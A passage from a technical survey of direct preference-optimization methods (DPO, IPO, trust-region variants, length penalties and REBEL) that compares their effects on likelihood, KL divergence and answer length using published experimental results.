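Leakage of this kind comes from shared parameters. In the bandits of Azar and colleagues, each response had its own score. A step on one pair raised the preferred response's score and lowered the rejected one's by the same amount, which always makes the preferred response more likely. In a network, lowering the rejected response's score also lowers the scores of similar responses, often including the preferred one.

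*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement" and traces its severe cases to pairs whose two responses are similar. In those cases, probability can move from the preferred response to responses with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it less likely to refuse. A pair of differently worded refusals would be a natural example, since lowering the probability of one could lower the probability of refusals in general.

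The paper measures this similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, computed from the model's internal representations of the two responses. Removing the pairs with high length-normalized scores prevented the loss of refusals. These results are for DPO, but a training step on a single pair has the same direction under IPO, so pairs of similar responses should cause the same problem there until the margin reaches its target.

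Rafailov and colleagues suggest a further, token-level cause. They treat the scores behind the model's next-token probabilities as estimates of future reward, Q. The value of a half-finished response is then β log Σ e^(Q/β), summed over all possible next tokens, including ones that never follow that text in the data. As β shrinks, this value approaches the largest single Q, so one token with an overestimated Q can dominate it. If this explanation is right, leakage should be greater at small β. They did not test it separately, and trends in the tree were similar at all three values of β, which gives it little support.

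### The penalty on stored pairs

Near h = 0, DPO and IPO both regularize the model by penalizing the average of ½h² over the stored pairs. If the two responses to a prompt are independent draws, this average equals the variance of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] across the stored responses to that prompt. If every log-ratio drops by the same amount, even 20 nats, the variance does not change, and neither does the penalty.

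In the summarization models of Tang and colleagues, this penalty and the true KL divergence rose together at large β but not at small β. Even at large β, the divergence rose by about 10 nats for each increase of 1 in the penalty.

The divergence and the penalty both grew about a hundredfold. Tang and colleagues describe the divergence as varying far more than the penalty, which is true only in absolute terms.

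They repeated the measurement with all six of their losses and found similar traces, with slightly larger swings in KL divergence under the logistic loss. A finite target may therefore help a little here, but the link between the stored pairs and the rest of the model's output is weak across the whole family of losses.

### Likelihood and quality in larger models

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of falling likelihoods under both losses, in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, for at most one epoch on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings of each. They then used a closed reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and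 several other models. For DPO and IPO they summed log-probabilities over tokens, so IPO's target applied to whole responses.

Neither a higher likelihood of the preferred responses nor a wider likelihood gap between preferred and rejected responses reliably improved the answers. The best checkpoints were in the middle of the range. Under both DPO and IPO, very wide gaps coincided with a loss of quality after about 1,000 steps, or half an epoch of UltraFeedback. A quadratic curve in the likelihood of the preferred responses fitted the win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line. This is modest evidence of a hump-shaped relationship, because a quadratic can never fit worse than a line.

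Shi and colleagues also measured the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens to see where the probability went. Entropy is high when the ten are about equally likely and low when one dominates. Under DPO and IPO, it rose at first as probability moved from the preferred tokens to plausible alternatives, and the answers became more varied and better. Entropy later fell, which they interpret as a sign that the preferred tokens had become less likely than other candidates and the model had begun to favor tokens that people would not choose. The turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability, so they propose it as a signal to stop training.

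With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens fell, so tokens outside the top ten were sampled more often. This hinge loss also averaged log-probabilities over tokens and left π_ref out of the margin, so the shape of the loss may not explain the difference.

IPO's finite target did not remove the pattern in these experiments. Shi and colleagues do not compare DPO and IPO at equal KL divergence, so the target may still have weakened the pattern.

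A common way to keep the likelihood from falling is to add the term −log π(y_w|x) to the loss, which rewards a high probability for the preferred response. Shi and colleagues added it to DPO, but not to IPO, with four weights at each of three values of β. Where the term hardly changed the likelihood, it hardly changed the quality of the answers, and too high a likelihood could also make them worse. This suggests that the falling likelihood is not the whole problem. Models with higher likelihoods did better on factual questions, so the best level probably depends on the task.

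### Moving the reference model

Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed changing π_ref during training, which they call the "trust region" (TR) approach. The hard version replaces π_ref with the current model every fixed number of steps. The soft version updates π_ref after every step to a weighted average of its own parameters and the current model's, with weight α on the current model's. They applied both versions to DPO and IPO, creating TR-DPO and TR-IPO.

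TR-IPO removes IPO's limit on how far the model can move from the original. Each hard replacement of the reference model resets h to zero, so the model can move another full target margin. On UltraFeedback, with a replacement every 32 steps, one epoch contains 14 replacements, and the total margin could reach 15 times the target. If quality depended on limiting the distance from the original model, TR-IPO should do worse than IPO.

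It usually did better. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models on Anthropic-HH and TL;DR and had GPT-4 compare 500 answers from each TR model with those of the corresponding ordinary method. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points, with α = 0.6 for soft updates and a replacement every 512 steps for hard ones:

| Dataset and model size | TR-DPO, soft | TR-DPO, hard | TR-IPO, soft | TR-IPO, hard |
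|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, 2.8B | +10.0 | +3.0 | +8.8 | +13.2 |
| Anthropic-HH, 6.9B | −5.6 | +2.2 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| Anthropic-HH, 12B | +4.0 | +5.2 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| TL;DR, 2.8B | +4.6 | +5.4 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| TL;DR, 6.9B | −7.8 | +8.4 | −9.0 | +14.3 |
| TL;DR, 12B | −1.2 | −3.6 | −9.0 | +9.2 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. Hard updates helped DPO by 3.4 points on average and IPO by 6.6. Soft updates made no clear difference overall, but they hurt IPO on the larger TL;DR models.

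The TL;DR gains are puzzling, because the stated dataset and batch sizes give only about 573 training steps. A single replacement at step 512 could affect only the last tenth of training, when the learning rate was already low. Replacing too often also hurt performance. With a replacement every 64 steps on Anthropic-HH, the 2.8B model lost to the ordinary method by about 21 points with either loss function.

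The gains were larger for Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback. Soft updates at α = 0.8 raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 27.3% for DPO and from 14.4% to 29.5% for IPO. The scores for ordinary DPO and IPO came from another paper, but they look comparable, since TR-DPO and TR-IPO scored 17.2% and 15.1% at α = 0.1, where the reference model moves slowly. From α = 0.2 to 0.7, both scores rose by about 8 points and stayed within a point of each other. In this experiment, the choice of reference model mattered much more than whether the loss was logistic or squared.

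Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared the methods at equal KL divergence from the original model, using the 2.8B Pythia. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL divergence, the TR and ordinary versions scored similarly. At higher divergence, ordinary DPO and IPO declined sooner, while the TR versions reached a higher peak. Updating the reference model therefore changed how scores varied with KL divergence, whereas changing the loss did not in Tang and colleagues' six-loss sweep.

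"Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment" compares TR-DPO at β = 0.03 with DPO at β = 0.01, which ended equally far from the original model. TR-DPO assigned higher probability to both the preferred and the rejected responses, and its answers were better. Since the two models differed in how much probability had moved to other responses but not in their distance from the original, this supports the view that such movement makes answers worse. The paper does not report the same check for IPO.

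Their explanation for the improvement is less convincing. The logistic loss flattens as margins grow, and they suggest that this prevents training from reversing an early fall in the probabilities of the stored responses. Replacing π_ref resets the margins and restores the curvature. But IPO's loss has the same curvature in h at every margin, and IPO still moved probability to responses outside the training pairs in the tree experiment and gained at least as much from hard updates.

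The tree results also suggest that leaked probability may return to the pair later in training, in which case IPO's target stopped training at a bad point. Replacing π_ref shifts h by a constant and does not change the direction of the gradient on a single pair, so TR-DPO and TR-IPO should follow the same path as the ordinary methods but go further along it. In the tree, both ended with more probability on the preferred sequence and less outside the pair. The optimizer could also explain the difference, because momentum and adaptive step sizes change the path.

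### Reweighting and a chi-squared penalty

Nguyen and colleagues reported that importance weighting, which gives more weight to pairs the current model is likely to generate, helped most at small β. If the weight is the product of the two responses' probability ratios and both log-probabilities fall by 20 nats, the weight shrinks by a factor of e^40 and the pair practically drops out of training. The pair would then stop pushing those probabilities down under DPO or IPO, but the weighting would not restore the probability already lost or add responses that were missing from the original pairs.

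Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024 adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. The term grows with the square of the probability ratio z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). This replaces log z in the loss with z + log z, which strongly limits increases in z. If the target is 10 nats and the rejected response's probability doesn't change, IPO would make the preferred response 22,000 times more likely, while the same squared loss with the chi-squared term would make it about 9 times more likely.

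The substitution does much less to stop both responses in a pair from becoming less likely together. In the example with β = 0.1, the new squared loss is 0.55 when the log-ratios are +2 and −8, because the preferred response has become 7.4 times as likely. When the log-ratios are −18 and −28, the loss is almost zero, because z is negligible for both responses and only the logarithms remain. The loss still has no term for responses outside the pairs, so any protection against probability shifting to them has to come from how the network generalizes.

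### Fresh samples

A more direct remedy is to have the model write new responses during training and a judge compare them. When the model shifts probability to an unfamiliar kind of response, it soon produces examples, and the judge can rank them lower. The squared penalty also works better, because its gradient on the model's own samples matches that of the KL divergence.

The six-loss sweep allows a rough comparison between training on new pairs and training on stored ones. Tang and colleagues trained its fixed opponent with an online version of IPO, which applies the squared loss to newly sampled pairs. That opponent easily beat the models trained on stored pairs, whichever loss they used, but the same preference model was used to train the opponent and to judge the results.

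*Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) compared training on an IPO loss with and without fresh samples. Online training, which used fresh samples, did clearly better, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the stored data alone could explain the gap. The offline models were better at telling preferred from rejected responses but worse at writing good ones. This would be expected if training sets the margins on stored pairs but only loosely constrains the rest of the model's output.

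Fresh responses may not be the only reason such methods do better. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) studied iterative DPO, which alternates between sampling and training, and found in controlled experiments that the explicit preference model used to label the new pairs is a key factor in its advantage. Zhang's method, DP3O, first trains such a model on the stored data and then uses its estimated probabilities in place of hard labels. A probability below 1 gives even the logistic loss a finite optimal margin, so part of the benefit could come from better targets on the stored pairs. Zhang's experiments concern DPO. Testing IPO would help separate the two effects, because IPO already has a finite target without the preference model.

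## Length exploitation

When training moves probability away from the stored responses, the probability often goes to longer ones. Longer answers can be better because they cover more, so length exploitation refers only to growth in length that raises the preference score without a matching gain in quality. Length is easy to measure, so it should be a convenient way to test whether a finite target margin restrains overoptimization. However, most experiments on length use only DPO.

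### From a small bias to doubled length

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on TL;DR and Anthropic-HH, using β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and sampled 256 answers from each model. The preferred responses in these datasets are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 37.9 tokens versus 35.2 in TL;DR and 79.6 versus 75.7 in Anthropic-HH. Yet the DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and they became longer as β fell.

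A short calculation shows how a bias of 2.7 tokens could have such a large effect. Suppose that length is all the model learns from TL;DR, so each extra token multiplies a response's probability by e^γ. Suppose also that lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 14, as in the dataset, and that the two lengths in a pair are independent. Under the squared loss, the best γ is then the target margin 1/β times 2.7/380, where 380 is the average squared difference in length. Under DPO, it is about twice as large. This reweighting raises the average length by γ times the variance, so a reference model that averages about 37 tokens would gain:

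| β | DPO | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 tokens | 3 tokens |
| 0.1 | 26 tokens | 13 tokens |
| 0.05 | 53 tokens | 26 tokens |

On these assumptions, IPO adds half as many tokens as DPO at the same β, but doubling β in DPO would give the same reduction. The KL divergence is half the variance times γ², so the choice of loss affects it only through γ. The two losses therefore give the same length at the same divergence.

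The growth in answer length varies widely between datasets and models. When Park and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-2 on UltraFeedback with DPO at β = 0.1, its answers on MT-Bench grew by only 9%, from 252 to 276 tokens. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's answers on a Russian chat benchmark grew by 49% after DPO training, from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens, and attributes the growth to a reward model that favoured long answers.

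### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues subtract α|y| from the reward in the original objective, where |y| is the response's length in tokens. The same derivation that leads to DPO then gives the loss

−log σ(βh + α|y_w| − α|y_l|).

When the preferred response is longer, the extra terms lower the loss before training begins, so the pair has less influence than one whose preferred response is shorter. At α = 0.05, a difference of 20 tokens shifts the argument of σ by 1, the same shift that 10 nats of margin produce at β = 0.1.

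The length penalty brought the average answer length much closer to the reference model's. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the datasets, the win rate rose slightly on Anthropic-HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 is known to favour longer answers, so a similar win rate at a much shorter length suggests that much of DPO's extra text added little.

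Park and colleagues also compared models with the same average answer length. Penalized models trained at a low β matched the length of ordinary DPO models at β = 0.5, but their win rates were almost 20% higher on Anthropic-HH and almost 15% higher on TL;DR. The penalized models had also moved further from the reference model. Raising β therefore keeps answers short only by limiting every other change too. IPO has the same drawback if its answers are shorter only because it stays closer to the reference model.

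With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the calculation above predicts summaries far shorter than the reference model's, but the penalized models wrote slightly longer ones. Either training stopped well short of the optimum for length, or something besides the length bias in the pairs made the summaries longer.

Answer length also grew early in training. In a two-epoch run on Anthropic-HH at β = 0.1, DPO's answers were almost twice as long as the reference model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. With the penalty, the win rate improved throughout training. The penalized model ended with a higher win rate than the unpenalized one, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

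Park and colleagues suggest that DPO first exploits the judge's preference for longer answers and then fails to learn subtler preferences. The timing of the length increase also gives some reason to doubt that a finite target would help. They do not report margins, but if most margins were still below IPO's target of 10 nats when the answers doubled in length, the squared loss would also have been widening them.

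Sampling new responses during training can make length exploitation worse. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that response length grew more when DPO alternated between training and collecting new pairs ranked by a reward model. Adding a length penalty let a 7-billion-parameter model reach a length-adjusted win rate of 50.5% against GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2 without a significant increase in length.

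### The regression on length

Park and colleagues examined DPO's implicit reward to find out why responses grew longer. The reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset. But length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on the trained model's own answers, which were not used in training.

Rafailov and colleagues extended this analysis to three sizes of Pythia. For each checkpoint, they sampled answers to held-out prompts and fitted

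log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = γ|y| + error.

Length explained much more of the variance for the 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models. At every size, it also explained more when the KL budget was small. One proposed explanation is that a model with limited capacity, or little room to move from the reference model, relies more on simple features such as length.

Part of the correlation would appear even if length played no role in training. In text sampled from the trained model, the average log-ratio per token is a KL divergence, which is positive, so the total tends to rise with length. For example, a model might have a KL divergence of 0.1 nats per token and write summaries averaging 76 tokens, with a standard deviation of 28 (both length figures are twice the dataset's). If the tokens' log-ratios vary independently, length would explain about a third of the variance in the total, even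 though the model has not learned to prefer long summaries.

This effect strengthens as the divergence grows, so it cannot explain why length mattered more at small KL budgets. The change in length's influence across KL budgets is better evidence for the hypothesis than the size of any one correlation. The difference between model sizes is harder to interpret because the 1B model also moved further from the reference model at the same β.

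The regression used models trained with DPO, so it provides no basis for ranking DPO against IPO. But it suggests a risk for any method that works by keeping the KL budget small. If models learn length first, a tighter constraint could make length a larger share of what they learn, even as their answers stay shorter.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8B model with the length penalty and compared it with ordinary DPO over a range of KL divergences. Both versions overoptimized, so length is only one of the features that DPO exploits. The researchers suggest that the penalty may even have made the decline worse. The penalized model had higher win rates after a correction for length but did worse than ordinary DPO at low divergence, perhaps partly because the judge preferred longer summaries.

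### How far and which feature

A constant target tells the model how large the margin should be, but not which difference between the responses should produce it. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) makes this explicit for a simple policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. Let each row of a matrix X hold the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. With a target margin of 1/β, IPO then becomes ordinary linear regression, with weights

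θ = (1/β) (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ1,

where 1 is a vector of ones. The paper uses a target of 1/(2β), which halves every weight. In either form, β only multiplies the result. If length has a quarter of the weight of some other feature at one β, it has a quarter at every β.

Suppose that the longer response wins 60% of the time, the more accurate response wins 80% of the time, and the two features are independent among the recorded choices. At β = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the optimal weights in nats are:

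| Feature | DPO, β = 0.1 | Squared, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | Squared, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 4.1 | 1.3 | 41 | 13 |
| More accurate response | 13.9 | 5.8 | 139 | 58 |

The squared loss gives length less weight than DPO does, in absolute terms and relative to accuracy (0.22 against 0.29). But it still rewards length, because length helps predict the label. Neither the data nor the target indicates whether people chose longer answers for their content or out of habit. The length penalty adds that judgment from outside by making the model discount length.

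Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) report a similar result in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They analyse DPO on one pair of equally long responses, with a policy that scores each word regardless of context. Training changes each word's score in proportion to how much more often the word appears in the preferred response than in the other, and the loss determines only the size of the overall change. The text that gains most is the word most overrepresented in the preferred response, repeated throughout.

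With many pairs, the loss also affects how much influence each pair has. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) points out that the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a difference in length changes the margin even when the average change per token is the same. Suppose every token has become 0.05 nats less likely, and one response has 200 tokens and the other 100. The margin is −5 nats if the longer response won and +5 if the shorter one did. At β = 0.1, DPO weights the pair with the longer winner 1.6 times as heavily as the other, while the squared loss weights it three times as heavily.

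*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that, among 1,000 random pairs, the DPO loss was larger where the preferred response was longer, and argues that this drives verbosity. If so, IPO with summed log-ratios could favour long answers more strongly than DPO early in training, although IPO's target is finite.

### Training on data with controlled length bias

Fisch and colleagues ran the most direct test of both losses on length-biased data. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human TL;DR preferences and used it to relabel all the pairs. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of cases, where "longer" meant at least 10% more tokens. They then drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the share of pairs won by the longer summary ranged from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points.

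The oracle labelled the pairs in every set, and only the mix of pairs changed. A model that learned the oracle's other criteria could therefore do well on all seven sets, while one that relied on length would learn to favour short summaries from some sets and long ones from others.

The policies and reward models all started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model. Each policy trained for 10,000 steps with batches of 16 pairs, about five passes over its data. Fisch and colleagues tried seven values of β from 0.01 to 100 for DPO and seven values of τ from 0.01 to 25 for IPO, and chose among them using validation data. They measured quality as the gain in average oracle reward over the fine-tuned starting model, which scored about −1.

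Their main alternative, distilled DPO, first trains a reward model r on the same biased pairs and then minimizes

(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − βh)².

This is a reward-regression loss that trains the margin towards the difference in reward scores divided by β. Fisch and colleagues note that IPO is the special case where the preferred response has a reward of 1 and the rejected one 0, which turns the expression into (1 − βh)².

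They also tested versions they call "pessimistic", which add a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π). One of these, the ensemble version, uses five reward models trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. For each batch, it uses the reward model that fits the current policy best.

All the methods improved on the fine-tuned model at every level of bias. Fisch and colleagues plot the scores without printing them, but they report the following comparisons:

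| Share of pairs won by the longer summary | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 to 50% | All three distilled methods beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01); the ensemble was generally best |
| Above 60% | Distilled DPO with one reward model was best and beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01) |

They do not report a significance test between DPO and IPO.

Distilled DPO and IPO use the same squared loss, so the shape of the loss cannot explain the difference between them, and their targets must matter. In a simplified analysis, the penalty added in the pessimistic version of ordinary DPO gives the logistic loss a finite optimal margin, which can equal IPO's. This version still showed no benefit relative to the distilled methods, so a finite margin was not enough to match them under either type of loss.

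The experiment does not show how much the squared loss contributes beyond the reward model's targets. Fisch and colleagues did not test a logistic loss trained on the reward model's probabilities, σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which has the same ideal margin as distilled DPO. If it performed as well, the benefit would come entirely from the reward model's labels.

It is also unclear why a single reward model helps, since it learns from the same biased pairs. Suppose the longer summary wins 80% of the time and length is the only feature. The reward model learns a reward gap of 1.39, and distillation gives the policy a margin of 1.39/β, which is also DPO's optimum. IPO's optimum would be only 0.6/β. Distillation with a single reward model thus has no built-in protection against length bias. It may help because the reward model generalizes better across pairs, or because the policy no longer memorizes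 hard labels.

The source of the ensemble's protection is clearer, since some of its reward models have a different length bias from the training data. When the data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched a reward model that had learned to favour long ones. This helped most when the training data disagreed with the oracle, which tends to favour longer summaries.

That leaning limits what we can learn from the experiment about length exploitation. Fisch and colleagues do not report how long the summaries were, and a model could gain oracle reward partly by writing more. The sets that usually favored short summaries test robustness to a misleading preference for brevity, the reverse of the usual problem. The sets in which the longer summary won 70% or 80% of the time are closer to that problem.

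In another test, on Anthropic's helpfulness data with no added length bias, distilled DPO and DPO each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons. The advantage of distillation therefore seems to depend on the bias in the data, though the task and the judge also changed. This test did not include IPO.

### Length at equal KL divergence

No published study appears to compare the output length of DPO and IPO at equal KL divergence. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports answer lengths on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, but without matching KL divergence. IPO's answers were shorter than DPO's from one starting model (675 against 921 tokens) and slightly longer from another (546 against 533).

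A comparison would also have to combine per-token log-ratios the same way for both losses. In TRL, IPO averages them while standard DPO sums them, so shorter answers from IPO could come from the averaging rather than the loss itself. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses DPO with average log-ratios at β = 5 to stop differences in length from affecting the reward gap. For two 200-token responses, this is equivalent to standard DPO at β = 0.025.

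Averaging over tokens seems to affect answer length. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) measured length and KL divergence for DPO, a length-normalized version called LN-DPO, and SimPO, which normalizes by length and has no reference model. At their best settings, the two normalized methods gave shorter answers and lower divergence than DPO. With less careful tuning, the difference in length shrank and DPO had the lower divergence, because many of its runs had barely improved on the starting model. All three methods use a logistic loss, so normalization can shorten answers without a finite target.

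## Regression onto reward differences: REBEL and related losses

Reward-regression losses replace IPO's constant target margin with one that grows with the difference between the two responses' reward scores. The best-known example is REBEL, from Zhaolin Gao and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the reward-model study). These losses bring back the separate reward model that DPO removed, so researchers can check whether the text improves as its score rises.

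### One REBEL update

REBEL repeats four steps:

1. Sample two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt. In the language experiments both come from the current model, π_t, although y′ may also come from a stored dataset.
2. Score both responses with the reward model.
3. Train a new model π on these pairs with the loss below.
4. Make π the current model and return to the first step.

The loss for one pair is

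(h_t/η − [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])²,

where h_t is the log-ratio margin of y over y′, measured against π_t instead of the original reference model. The coefficient η plays the part of 1/β, and the loss is zero when h_t equals η times the score gap.

Suppose η = 1, y scores 3.0 and y′ scores 1.5. The target margin is 1.5 nats, and reaching it multiplies the ratio of y's probability to that of y′ by about 4.5. The loss starts at 2.25, falls to 0.25 when the margin reaches 1 nat, and is 0.25 again if the margin overshoots to 2 nats. If y′ had scored 2.9, the target would have been 0.1 nats.

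As in TR-IPO, the last step resets the margin to zero, so without another constraint, each round could add another 1.5 nats. In the summarization experiments, Gao and colleagues limited the total margin against the starting model π_0 by subtracting 0.05 · log[π_t(y|x)/π_0(y|x)] from each response's score. When that margin reaches 10 nats, the penalty cuts the gap in the example from 1.5 to 1.0, and at 30 nats it cuts the gap to zero. The optimum of the original RLHF objective with β = 0.05 is also at 30 nats. Over many rounds, therefore, η mainly affects the speed of training, while the penalty determines how large the margin can get.

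The regression targets also include the reward model's errors. If the reward model gives a response one extra point for padding, REBEL adds one nat to that pair's target at η = 1, just as it would for a real improvement. Because the loss is squared, pairs with large reward gaps contribute the most to it. In the largest summarization experiment, scores on the validation set ranged from −6.81 to 7.31. A pair with those two scores would start with a loss of about 200, compared with 1 for a pair whose scores differ by 1.

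Gao and colleagues prove that after T rounds of REBEL, at least one of the trained models has an average reward score within a constant times √(1/T) + √(Cε) of any comparison policy's. Here ε is the average squared error of the regression, and C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution that supplied y′. The guarantee is for the reward model's score, so it may not hold for actual response quality if the reward model is wrong.

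### Reward score and win rate on summaries

Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with other methods on TL;DR, using Pythia models. Offline DPO trained on the stored human preferences at β = 0.05. The other methods sampled new summaries during training and scored them with a reward model of the same size as the policy. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Iterative DPO follows the same steps as REBEL but keeps only the order of the two scores and applies the logistic loss. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries per model with human-written ones, and the results are averages over three seeds:

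| Method | Win rate, 1.4B | Reward score, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | Reward score, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9% | −0.51 | – | 28.2% | −0.38 | – |
| Offline DPO | 42.7% | 0.10 | 29.6 | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

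At 6.9B parameters, REBEL won 78.1% of its comparisons and offline DPO won 68.4%. PPO won 77.6%, and RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average of the others, won 77.9% with four samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues took the PPO and RLOO figures from other papers, and the differences between REBEL, PPO and RLOO are too small to separate them.

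Reward score and judged quality differ most clearly in the 2.8B offline DPO run. It scored slightly higher than iterative DPO and PPO on the reward model, but its win rate was 9 points below iterative DPO's and 14 below PPO's. It had also moved more than twice as far from the starting model as either of them. At 1.4B the mismatch was reversed, with offline DPO trailing iterative DPO by 1.63 points of reward but only 4.5 points of win rate.

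The 2.8B result is not reward hacking in the strict sense, because offline DPO never trained on the reward score. The reward model learned from the same preference pairs, so it may have picked up the same quirks as the DPO model. The result does show that a high score is a poor guarantee of quality at a KL divergence of 64 nats. Length could explain some of the gap. The experiments capped summaries at 53 tokens, and REBEL's reward penalized summaries that ran over. Offline DPO had no such penalty, and it roughly doubled summary length in experiments by Park and colleagues. If that happened here, many of the summaries shown to GPT-4 would have been cut off.

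REBEL had the highest reward score and win rate at both model sizes, so its final models show no sign of reward hacking. A test of η at 2.8B supports this, since the reward score and win rate both rose with KL divergence, which was 10.4 nats at η = 0.3, 14.2 at 0.7, 16.9 at 2.0 and 29.0 at 1.0. These runs probably stopped before any decline. Gao and colleagues also plotted scores against KL divergence throughout training, and REBEL reached higher scores than PPO at somewhat larger divergence. That plot cannot reveal overoptimization because its scores came only from the reward model.

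Oddly, η = 2.0 left the model closer to the starting point than η = 1.0, although its targets were twice as wide. Near zero, iterative DPO's logistic loss at β = 0.05 acts like a squared loss with a target of 40 nats, while REBEL's targets were probably a few nats, yet the 2.8B models trained with the two methods ended about equally far from the start. The learning rate, the number of steps on each batch and the shared penalty of 0.05 may have mattered more than the size of the target.

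### The same samples in chat

In a chat experiment, Gao and colleagues gave REBEL and DPO identical data. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored them. Both methods trained on the best and worst of the five. REBEL then continued for two more iterations with new answers:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
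|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 22.6% | 22.3 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 44.9% | 41.6% | 34.0 | 8.11 |
| REBEL, iteration 1 | 48.3% | 41.8% | 34.5 | 8.13 |
| REBEL, iteration 2 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 30.4 | 8.07 |
| REBEL, iteration 3 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 30.0 | 8.01 |

On the same data, REBEL's lead over DPO was 3.4 points after length adjustment and close to zero on the other measures. The source of the answers made a much larger difference. Gao and colleagues cite a length-adjusted win rate of about 28% for DPO trained on UltraFeedback's original pairs, 17 points lower than for DPO trained on the model's own answers with ArmoRM's labels.

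Further optimization in a second iteration raised the AlpacaEval scores but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 4 points. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts. On AlpacaEval, the raw win rate rose by 6.7 points and the length-adjusted one by only 1.7, as one would expect if the answers had grown longer.

This experiment provides little evidence about finite targets, because η was a million in the first iteration. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, report average ArmoRM scores between 0.12 and 0.20 for similar models, so a gap of 0.02 is plausible for a typical pair. With that gap, the target is 20,000 nats. At a margin of 200 nats, the squared loss's gradient with respect to the margin would still be 99% of its initial size, so training never came near the target, beyond which the loss would start to shrink the margin. In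 the later iterations, η was 10,000 and then 100, so the same gap gives targets of 200 and 2 nats. Training also had no penalty on distance from the starting model. In the first iteration, REBEL therefore widened margins more persistently than DPO, at a rate that depended on the reward gap.

### Squared and logistic losses on the same rewards

REBEL differs from offline DPO in its loss shape, its use of graded rewards and its use of fresh samples. To isolate the effect of the loss shape, an experiment must compare squared and logistic losses using the same responses and graded rewards. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters in the NVIDIA study *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*.

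| Comparison | Loss shape | Rewards | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL and offline DPO, summaries | differs | differ | differ |
| REBEL and iterative DPO, summaries | differs | differ | same procedure |
| REBEL's first iteration and DPO, chat | differs | differ | same |
| Graded logistic loss and DPO, Sun and colleagues | same | differ | same |
| Squared and graded logistic loss, Sun and colleagues | differs | same | same |

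Let b be the reward gap multiplied by a scale factor. The squared loss is ½(βh − b)². The graded logistic loss turns b and βh into preference probabilities, σ(b) and σ(βh), and measures the KL divergence between them. Both losses reach their minimum at βh = b, so both have a finite target, and DPO is the limit of the graded logistic loss as b goes to infinity. The derivatives with respect to βh are βh − b for the squared loss and σ(βh) − σ(b) for the logistic one. For b = 2 they are:

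| βh | Squared | Graded logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −0.38 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +2 | +0.10 |
| 10 | +8 | +0.12 |

As in DPO, the logistic gradient is bounded. It also nearly vanishes when both preferences are confident, even if they differ in strength. With b = 10 and βh = 5, the squared-loss gradient has magnitude 5, while the logistic gradient has magnitude of about 0.007.

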